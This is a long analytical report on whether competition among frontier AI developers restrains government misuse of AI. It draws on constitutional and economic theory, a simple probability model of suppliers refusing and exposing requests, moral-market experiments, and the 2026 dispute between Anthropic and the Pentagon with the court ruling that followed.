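# Multiple independent AI developers as a check on state power

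## The question and the parties

Governments use artificial intelligence to read documents, write software, plan operations and search communications. They seldom build the most capable systems themselves, and instead buy them from a handful of companies. A government that wants to use AI against its own citizens therefore has to get the technology from a supplier that may object.

There are two opposing claims about how having several AI developers affects state power. One is that it restrains a government, because some developers will refuse to take part in abuse. If only one company builds the technology, the government needs only one compliant chief executive. If five do, officials have to deal with five managements and five workforces, any of which may refuse or talk to the press. The other claim is that one developer's agreement is enough, and the more developers there are, the more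 likely a government is to find one that agrees. In the classic example, the US National Security Agency got access to an enormous amount of communications traffic through one "highly collaborative" telephone company, AT&T, according to *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the Harvard Law Review.

The argument became concrete for AI in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. It also bears on proposals to merge frontier development into one project. People who favour having many developers often do so for other reasons. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, wanted competition because it drives innovation and because a "digital monoculture" of near-identical systems would share the same weaknesses. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*,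 worried about the companies, which in his view had begun to act as governors of the technology. Both may be right, but their arguments don't show that having many developers would restrain a state.

### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Supplier is a broader term for any company that sells or provides a product, service or data to a state, including telephone carriers and cloud companies.

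Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the leading AI developers in late 2026. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a three-lab race in October, with Anthropic ahead on one index of model ability and Google ahead in Arena, which ranks models by the answers people prefer. By late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted only two contenders. The best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic had tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of language-model capability that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

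A larger group of developers trails them. The table lists a leading model from each of nine developers, with its Epoch AI score from mid-2026. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

| Developer | Country | Model and release | Score | Weights open to download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | No |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 161.0 | No |
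| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 155.1 | No |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 154.6 | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.2 | No |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.7 | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 149.7 | Yes |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 148.9 | No |

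The order is only approximate, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 158 to 169 and overlaps with Google's. The table also goes out of date quickly. Three of the American companies released new models in a single week of July, according to Euronews's *OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI push new AI models* (2026). SpaceXAI is xAI under its new owner, SpaceX.

Developers' rankings also depend on the measure used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has xAI second on Arena in March 2026, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503, while on Epoch AI's index it trails three Chinese firms that let anyone download their models. Stanford HAI considers the gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023 and never less than four. Which source is the better guide depends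 on what a government wants to do. An interior ministry that wants to summarise a million intercepted letters needs a model that reads competently, and several of these models would be good enough.

Leads on the index are usually short. GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A government that lost access to the best model would therefore probably see a rival match it within about three months, at least on public tests. Getting the rival's model into working systems can take far longer.

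### Three ways a state gets it

A government ordinarily gets an AI model by buying it under a contract, which often includes a usage policy listing what the customer may not do with the model. The company can decline to sell, either altogether or for a given purpose, and both count as refusal. The government can then go to another company that agrees, which is substitution. The dispute between the two claims depends almost entirely on how easy substitution is.

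A state can also use a court order or a new law to compel a company to hand over data or provide help. The number of developers then matters less than where they are based. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Five rival American companies may take different approaches, but Congress can legislate for all of them.

The remaining route is for the state to run a model itself. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, by Konwinski's account, but downloading an open-weight model costs very little. Anybody can download such a model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing consent, so no company can cut off a government that runs one on its own computers. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, about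 the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even if every company that sells access to a closed model refused to serve it, a state with enough computing power and skilled staff could therefore still use models roughly as capable as the best ones of a few months earlier.

### What misuse means, and what a check does

In this report, state misuse means officials using AI to break the law, escape legal oversight, suppress opponents or seize power. The definition includes the last two because a government can abuse its power legally, for example by passing a statute against its opponents and then using AI to hunt them. Many other lawful uses are contested. If a company refuses to work on a weapons programme that an elected legislature funded and courts allow, it obstructs public policy and does not check any abuse. These cases need their own label because a company's power to refuse works the same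 way whether or not it is checking misuse.

A check is anything that stops, delays or exposes state misuse, or makes it harder. People who argue about whether companies "can check" a government often have very different effects in mind.

Developers can stop a misuse by refusing only if the state has no other way to carry it out. A security service's project would end if only frontier models could run the system it wanted, every frontier developer refused, and no court or statute could force them to comply. If any of these conditions failed, the project could continue.

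Examples of delay are easier to find. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to help the FBI open a dead terrorist's locked iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside party found another way in. The search was contested, but a judge had approved it, so the case illustrates how a company can delay the state, not how a state can misuse its power.

A developer's refusal can hinder a state without stopping it. A ministry that falls back on an open-weight model gets a weaker tool and must find its own computers and engineers to run it.

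An employee can expose an arrangement even when the company's management has agreed to everything. The public learned of AT&T's arrangement with the National Security Agency because an AT&T engineer disclosed it. This one example fits poorly with both claims, because the leak came from inside the company that cooperated.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope that private rivals might restrain a state borrows from older thinking about power, and the borrowing is looser than it looks.

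The oldest source, *The Federalist 51* (Madison 1788), defends the proposed US constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, though internal evidence favours James Madison.) Madison thought written limits on government were inadequate by themselves, so the branches should be arranged to give each a motive to restrain the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He saw "opposite and rival interests" used this way in private affairs too, which suggests extending the argument to companies. But he thought each branch needed a will of its own, with as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and constitutional means to resist them. None should depend on another for its pay, or its independence "would be merely nominal".

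AI developers meet the first condition fairly well, since government officials do not appoint their chief executives. They do worse on the second when the government is a large customer. They barely meet the third, because a usage policy is a clause in a contract that the other party can decline to renew. Madison also saw problems with having only the power to refuse. He warned that a president with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

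Madison's second argument, about numbers, fits even less well. He wrote that a large republic protects minorities because it contains so many interests and sects that an oppressive majority can seldom form. A government buying AI needs only one willing company, not a coalition, and having more companies to choose from makes a willing one easier to find.

John Kenneth Galbraith carried the idea into economics in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists had looked to competitors to restrain a powerful firm. Galbraith held that this restraint had mostly disappeared in industries with a few large companies, and that another had developed, "not with competitors but with customers or suppliers". Vance (1954) reprints the passage in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, a hostile review in a Trotskyist journal. Galbraith's examples were large buyers that pressed large sellers for lower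 prices, such as car makers that won discounts on steel.

When a government is the powerful buyer, Galbraith's theory makes a strong seller the check on it, and a seller is strong when it has few rivals. This favors having fewer developers. Later economics points the same way. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, explains that sellers find it hard to hold a common line against a large buyer because each could gain so much by breaking ranks and winning its business. He also cites two studies, of pharmaceuticals and of hospital services, in which big buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. If companies bargain over usage policies as they do over prices, a government should be able to get developers competing for its business to loosen their restrictions, though a firm may treat matters of conscience differently from profits.

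Relying on one strong developer to check the one strong state is open to an objection that Alexander (2020) raises against Galbraith in *Countervailing Power*. She argues that a single seller and a single buyer soon notice that they gain more by cooperating at the expense of everyone downstream than by restraining each other, and that they can do this without an explicit agreement. Her main exception is a government that bargains on behalf of the public, which doesn't apply here because a government bent on misuse has stopped doing so.

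The closest earlier argument is in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), a Stanford Law Review article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. He argued that Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had become a restraint on government surveillance, because they stand between the agencies and the data and have financial and ideological reasons to resist. He was answering scholars who feared that a few giant technology companies would make surveillance easier, since a government can pressure a few firms more readily than many small ones. The companies insist on formal procedure, go to court, design products that make surveillance harder, and rally public opinion and legislators. Much of the effect is indirect, because a company that litigates or campaigns brings in judges and members of Congress who would otherwise not hear about the surveillance.

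In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein grants that companies undermine democratic control when their engineering puts lawful searches out of reach. Companies also do not routinely resist government requests. The Harvard Law Review's survey reports that over one six-month period Google received 16,823 government requests concerning 33,709 accounts and produced at least some information for about 80 per cent of them. Most were presumably lawful, so the figure is a poor measure of misuse, but it suggests that stands like Apple's are the exception.

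Part of this applies directly to AI companies, which hold records of their users' conversations. When an agency asks for those records, the companies are surveillance intermediaries in exactly Rozenshtein's sense, and they can sue and campaign as Apple did. Google could not have helped the FBI with that iPhone, because only Apple could write and sign the software the FBI wanted. Likewise, each of Rozenshtein's companies is the only holder of its own users' data, so adding more companies gives the government no way around any of them. If the government instead wants a model to read messages it has intercepted, it can use any developer's model that is good enough. Rozenshtein's companies also earned their money from the people under surveillance, who could reward them for resisting, while an AI developer under government contract is paid by the agency doing the surveillance.

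## Refusing and exposing: what each added supplier changes

If one developer refuses a government's request, each additional developer gives the government another chance to find one that agrees. But each developer it asks also learns of the request and might publish it. This report uses a small model of its own to illustrate how these two effects combine. The model's numbers are invented, so it can show which quantities matter but not how large they are for real companies.

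### A state that asks one supplier after another

Suppose a state wants help with something it has to keep secret, and n suppliers can provide it. The state approaches them one at a time. Each refuses with probability p, whatever the others do. A supplier that refuses makes the request public with probability q, which ends the search. The search also ends when a supplier agrees or when there are none left to ask.

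If refusers never expose the request (q = 0), the state fails only when all n suppliers refuse, which happens with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.8, the state fails 80 per cent of the time with one supplier, 51 per cent with three and 33 per cent with five.

Suppose each supplier refuses with probability p, and a supplier that refuses goes public with probability q. An approach then ends in agreement with probability 1 − p, a public refusal with probability pq, or a quiet refusal with probability a = p(1 − q). The state moves on only after a quiet refusal, so it reaches the second supplier with probability a, the third with probability a², and so on. With n suppliers, its chance of getting the service in secret is therefore (1 − p)(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − p)(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a). Its chance of exposure is the same expression with pq in place of 1 − p. The table gives the results when p = 0.8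 and one refuser in ten goes public (q = 0.1).

| Suppliers | Secret service | Exposure | Every supplier refuses quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Going from one supplier to five nearly triples both the state's chance of getting what it wants in secret and its chance of being exposed. As suppliers are added, refusal stops less misuse, but more of it comes to light. With an unlimited number of suppliers, the state would be served in secret 71 per cent of the time and exposed the other 29 per cent.

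### Why more suppliers do not deter the state

Fear of exposure might also keep the state from asking at all. Let V be the value of secret service to the state, and let L be the harm from exposure, through lost votes, lawsuits or resignations. A quiet refusal does the state no harm. Each approach is then worth V(1 − p) − Lpq on average. The whole search is worth that amount multiplied by (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a), the average number of suppliers the state approaches (about 2.9 when there are five).

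The multiplier is always positive, so it changes the size of the expected gain or loss from asking but cannot turn a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss. Asking is worthwhile when V(1 − p) exceeds Lpq, a condition that does not depend on n. With the numbers in the table, asking is worthwhile unless the loss from exposure would be more than 2.5 times the value of the service. A ministry willing to ask a sole supplier would therefore also be willing to ask the first of five, and after a quiet refusal it faces the same odds with the next one.

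In this simple case, having several suppliers gives no protection against a state that is willing to ask, because each one is another chance to find a supplier that agrees. A state deterred from asking several suppliers would also have been deterred from asking one. How often refusers go public matters far more. If half of them did (q = 0.5), asking would be worthwhile only when the harm to the state from exposure was less than half of V. A state that asked five such suppliers would get the service secretly 33 per cent of the time and be exposed 66 per cent of the time.

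People inside the company that agrees can also go public, as the AT&T engineer did. Suppose that happens one time in five, and the state then loses the service and also suffers the loss from exposure, L. Asking is then worthwhile for the state only if L is less than about 1.3 times V, down from 2.5 times. This limit still doesn't depend on the number of suppliers.

### Changing the assumptions

Real suppliers don't decide independently, because they hire from the same pool of engineers, read the same newspapers and answer to the same courts. Suppose that half the time all the suppliers decide alike, and half the time each decides alone, with every supplier still refusing 80 per cent of the time overall. All five then refuse with probability 0.56, up from 0.33. One refusal also makes it more likely that the others will refuse. After one quiet refusal, the chance that the next supplier agrees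 drops from 0.20 to 0.10, and a second approach is worthwhile only if the harm to the state from exposure is less than about 1.1 times V. A state that would lose twice V from exposure would ask one company and, if refused, give up. Here the developers' common outlook restrains the state more than their number does. A common outlook could also help the state, since a threat against the whole industry might make every company give in at once.

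A state would also not ask suppliers in random order. The average chance of refusal could still be 0.8 if four suppliers refused nine times in ten and the fifth only four times in ten. A state that knew this would ask the fifth first, get the service 60 per cent of the time and be exposed 4 per cent of the time. Asking would be worthwhile unless the harm from exposure exceeded fifteen times V. Diversity among suppliers is usually a reason for wanting several of them, but it also makes it likely that one will be pliable.

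The model also treats every supplier's product as equally good. If the supplier with the best product refuses, the state gets less value from a replacement, and this shortfall is the capability gap. With a gap of 40 per cent, approaching a second supplier is worthwhile only if the state would lose less than 1.5 times V from exposure. The gap between the leading AI models is probably much smaller than 40 per cent for most office work, and a state that can fall back on an open-weight model needs a supplier only for what a better model adds.

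Switching time, the time a state needs to replace one supplier's product with another's in working systems, also reduces the value of a replacement. An official who wants to find protest organisers before an election in May has no use for a system that works in August. If each change of supplier halved the value of the service, a state that would lose as much from exposure as the service was originally worth would ask only two suppliers, however many there were. Its chance of getting help would then be 0.34 instead of 0.58. The Pentagon's attempt to replace Anthropic in 2026 is a real example of switching time.

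The model assumes that the state stops asking once a supplier exposes its request, but a government can wait for the scandal to pass and ask again. If the first of five suppliers refuses and goes public, and the other four are as willing as before, the probability that at least one of them agrees is 0.59. If the publicity makes them firmer, so that each now refuses 95 times in 100, the probability falls to 0.19. This large drop depends on the other suppliers paying attention. Even then, five suppliers are no safer than one with the same scruples, because a sole supplier that refused for good would have left the state with nothing. Exposure might also embolden a rival that sees a chance to win the contract.

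Firmness could still deter a state in advance. If exposure also made every supplier wary of the state's ordinary business, L would grow with the number of companies the state relied on. But a state that relied on one company for everything would have even more to lose from quarrelling with it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A well-known argument in the ethics of risky research has the same arithmetic. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. All of them want the common good. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful step therefore happens if even one person's estimate is positive, which becomes more likely as the number of people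 grows. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about half.

This is the model with q = 0 if "publish the recipe" is replaced with "supply the state". Even if every developer ignored profit and sincerely tried to judge whether a request was abusive, a government with enough developers to ask would eventually find one that judged wrongly.

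Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a "spoiler" version in which any one member of a group can block something good, as with the veto in the UN Security Council. A supplier that publishes a secret request is a spoiler in this sense. Publication is welcome when it exposes an abuse, but suppliers can also leak lawful operations that ought to stay secret, and more of these leak as more companies know about them.

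One of their remedies also applies to suppliers. Each person should assume that everyone else has judged the action harmful when estimating its value, because only in that case does their own decision determine the outcome. In one worked example, this raises the estimate needed before acting from zero to 0.54 for two people and to 1 for four. A company about to accept a troubling contract could similarly reason that if its agreement makes any difference, the others have refused, perhaps because they noticed something it missed. But a company can rarely tell how many others the state has already approached.

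Bostrom and colleagues propose that when any member of a group could act alone, each should generally defer to the group, but they concede that this rule looks bad for whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and defends acting alone in general. Where a state might misuse AI, companies should be slow to supply it when others have refused, but an employee with evidence of a crime shouldn't wait for most of the people who share the secret to agree.

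### "Someone else will do it anyway"

So far p has not depended on how many rivals a supplier has. But a manager who expects a competitor to take the contract may see little point in refusing it. If so, p falls as n rises, and the condition for asking does depend on the number of suppliers, in a way that favours the state.

Arms exporters often use the excuse that if they don't sell, someone else will. When British members of parliament moved to suspend weapons sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would happily take Britain's place. Economists have used experiments with money and mice to try to measure how much this excuse influences people.

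In the best-known experiment, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) compared people who decided alone with people who traded. As Draxler (2013) reports in *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people each chose between €10 and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. Another 72 formed pairs of buyer and seller who bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they struck a deal. A larger market had seven buyers and nine sellers. Of the people deciding alone, 46 per cent accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less, compared with 72 per cent of sellers in the pairs and 76 per cent of sellers in the larger market. When the researchers replaced the mice with coupons, people in markets behaved much like people deciding alone. In a university press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk connected the result to the saying that if I don't buy or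 sell, someone else will.

The conclusion that markets caused the change has not held up well. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that almost the same share of mice died in the pairs (47.7 per cent) as among people deciding alone (45.9 per cent). They also objected that the two settings differed in several ways at once. One difference that turned out to matter was that people alone decided once, whereas traders played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran the comparison in Zurich with 666 subjects and a donation for leprosy surgery in place of the mouse. They reproduced the original gap, with 41.2 per cent for people alone and 74.5 per cent for traders. The gap disappeared when both groups decided only once (41.2 against 41.8 per cent). When both had ten rounds, the shares were 69.4 and 74.5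 per cent, a difference well within chance. Repetition, not trading, had lowered people's standards. This is still a concern where a government can keep repeating a request.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports a later experiment that tested replaceability directly. Each of 252 people made only one decision, so repetition could not affect the results. Of these, 124 decided alone about one mouse, as before, and the other 128 were in groups of eight with eight mice. Anyone who chose the money got €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person in a group chose it, all eight mice died. The share taking the money was 46.0 per cent among people deciding alone and 58.6 per cent among those in groups, and every mouse in every group died. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were much more willing to take the money.

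Most of the extra deaths occurred because one person taking the money was enough, and few because people in groups had weaker scruples. If people in groups had behaved as people did alone, at least one of eight would still have taken the money more than 99 times in 100. Weaker scruples matter more when there are fewer participants and each is more likely to refuse. If, purely for illustration, companies shifted in the same proportion, a supplier with rivals would agree about 25 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the chance that all five refuse would fall from 0.33 to 0.23. Asking would then be worthwhile unless the harm from exposure exceeded 3.4 times V, up from 2.5.

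Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people and a €15 donation to a children's cancer charity in place of the mouse. The share who took the money rose from 39.7 per cent when people decided alone to 58.3 per cent in groups, and no group made its donation. In a further version, people chose in turn and could see what those before them had done, which is closer to a state going from company to company. In that version, 72.1 per cent took the money, and only two of the 30 groups kept their donation. About a third of people took the money while the donation was intact, and about 95 per cent did once someone had destroyed it. An official who can persuade a company that a rival has already signed is using the same effect, and a public refusal by the rival prevents this.

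People chose selfishly more often with experience, because they had at first overestimated how much their own choice counted. When the groups that chose simultaneously learned their result and played again, the selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone. In the mouse experiment, about 18 per cent of those who felt certain that their choice would change nothing still turned the money down. Such people can't stop a state that needs only one supplier to agree, but they may be the most likely to speak up.

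Clear norms seem to weaken the excuse that "someone else will do it." *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that people did not use this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did where no norm existed. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) puts this more cautiously, as a possibility consistent with the data. If the pattern holds for companies, they should be least tempted by the excuse over plain abuses, such as helping officials rig an election, and most tempted over contested uses.

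These experiments studied individuals, mostly students, who made anonymous choices for small sums. A company has a board, lawyers, customers and a workforce that may quit, and a government can punish it for refusing. Results also depend heavily on experimental design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects morals, then ran them all with 18,123 participants. On average, competition had a small harmful effect, about a twelfth of a standard deviation, and the true effects varied between designs by about twice that. The most important limitation is that a person who refused in the mouse and charity groups had no way to expose the others and stop them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about p but don't measure q, which matters so much in the model.

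### What refusal costs a company with rivals

Competition can lower p without anyone making excuses. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) treats ethical conduct as something a firm's owner values and spends more on when richer. If a rival cuts costs by employing children, prices fall, the owner's income falls, and the owner spends less on behaving ethically. Shleifer finds the same pressure behind bribery and manipulated accounts, which people usually blame on greed. Persuasion works better on firms that face less competition. Protesters can discourage Nike from using child labour because Nike earns extra profit from its name, while an anonymous subcontractor with thin margins might not survive giving it up.

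Refusing a government contract reduces revenue rather than raising costs, but the same reasoning applies. A developer with a comfortable lead and high profits can afford to refuse more easily than one that needs the money to pay for its next model and has rivals a few months behind. By this reasoning, the suppliers with the fewest competitors are best able to refuse, which agrees with Galbraith's view that a strong seller is the check on a strong buyer. Shleifer is nevertheless optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour. That may take decades, so it would not restrain a government that wants a surveillance system this year.

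Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim. In their theoretical model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, and profitable suppliers behave as they did before. The exception is that competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. A state would otherwise find these suppliers the hardest to persuade.

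## Replacing a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, but the Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Anthropic's product from its own systems. Lawsuits in two courts made much of the private correspondence public. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the dispute from emails, memos and sworn statements, and neither side contested most of the facts.

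### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) could also use Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

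Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would identify a target and launch the strike. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

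In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

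Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, it made the narrower claim that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it thought Anthropic was the wrong one.

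The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, and Anthropic feared that the law had gaps. Under this report's definitions, these uses were contested, and Anthropic wanted to rule out in advance some that might become state misuse. The episode is therefore good evidence about how a state replaces a supplier that refuses, but weaker evidence about abuse, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon was planning any.

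### The deadline

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would hold a veto over the Pentagon. His remarks reflected the view that having several developers strengthens the buyer.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

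Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

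OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published.

On 2 March Michael signed a four-page memo justifying the designation. It warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the draft did not lead to an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September.

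### How long the replacement took

Civilian agencies cut off Claude in days, while the Pentagon was still removing it in September.

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform it runs for federal agencies |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
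| 2 March | Treasury | Announced the end of all use, and had removed the models by the end of that week |
| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude for Government |
| Early March | Offices of the Department of Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products |
| Mid-September | Pentagon | Official claim that the change was 90 per cent complete |
| October | Pentagon | Stated that its use of Claude had ended |

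The early dates are when agencies blocked Claude, and some agencies had not yet decided what would replace it. On 2 March, while the Department of Health and Human Services was already shutting off Claude, it was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Blocking a chat assistant is quick because employees can open another one or go back to doing the work themselves. The Pentagon had a harder task because the order also covered its contractors, who had built Claude into products or used it to make them. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their defence contracts. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, did move its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

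By the Pentagon's own count, a tenth of the work remained in mid-September, about 200 days after the ban and two weeks after the 180-day deadline. Going by the October statement, the whole change took more than seven months. That end date is uncertain because the BBC's sources disagreed about Maven, a targeting and intelligence system. The percentage also doesn't show which systems remained. If the last tenth included the targeting software, progress on the first nine-tenths is a poor guide to how soon the state could do without the supplier.

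The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, which may be longer than it needed. Hegseth had allowed six months from the start, and Claude kept running in the meantime, so no unit had to choose between a hurried replacement and no system at all. The litigation probably added little time. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the bans, but she wrote that it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other providers. A separate designation under another statute stayed in force throughout.

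The Pentagon also changed how it buys AI. On 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, it concluded agreements with eight companies, and Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake. If several models already run inside the same systems, the Pentagon can drop one and move its work to others that are already installed and tested, so the next refusal would delay it for much less than seven months. Any state can buy this protection as long as several developers are willing to sell, though each added developer is another possible source of leaks.

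### The model the government still wanted

The government still wanted Anthropic's newest model after banning the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access, with free support for national security customers. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only seven weeks earlier.

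The leading developers differed little in capability for ordinary work, but the case of Mythos suggests that the gap in a particular field can be wide enough to send officials back to a company they have just denounced. That could give the company some leverage.

Anthropic did not use Mythos as leverage. It offered the model to the government while the designation stood and did not make access depend on the two limits or on lifting the ban. The officials' interest did not lead the Pentagon to withdraw the designation either. A lead in capability gives a supplier bargaining power only if the supplier is prepared to withhold the product, and Anthropic wanted government systems to have Mythos.

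### Two statutes

Hegseth used two laws at once, both of which let officials exclude a vendor from certain contracts as a supply-chain risk. Legal challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of the military code, after a 2010 report described the threat of attacks on Pentagon systems through the global technology industry. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Pentagon must decide in writing that doing so is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The law gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' business outside those systems.

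The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. An agency must normally warn the supplier and hear its answer before excluding it, but may postpone these steps when national security is urgent. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review such an exclusion. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one before Lin in California.

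### Lin's ruling: retaliation

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on nearly all its claims. Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The government had argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin answered that contract terms can raise questions of great public importance, and that Anthropic had explained its limits in public as well as in private.

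Lin relied on officials' own writing as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after he refused the clause. Lin was not persuaded, because the same limits had applied for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

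The security argument had also weakened by then. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach an installed model. The remaining argument was that the government distrusted Anthropic. Lin found this claim hard to reconcile with Michael's hopeful email of 4 March, the talks about Mythos, and Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential to national security.

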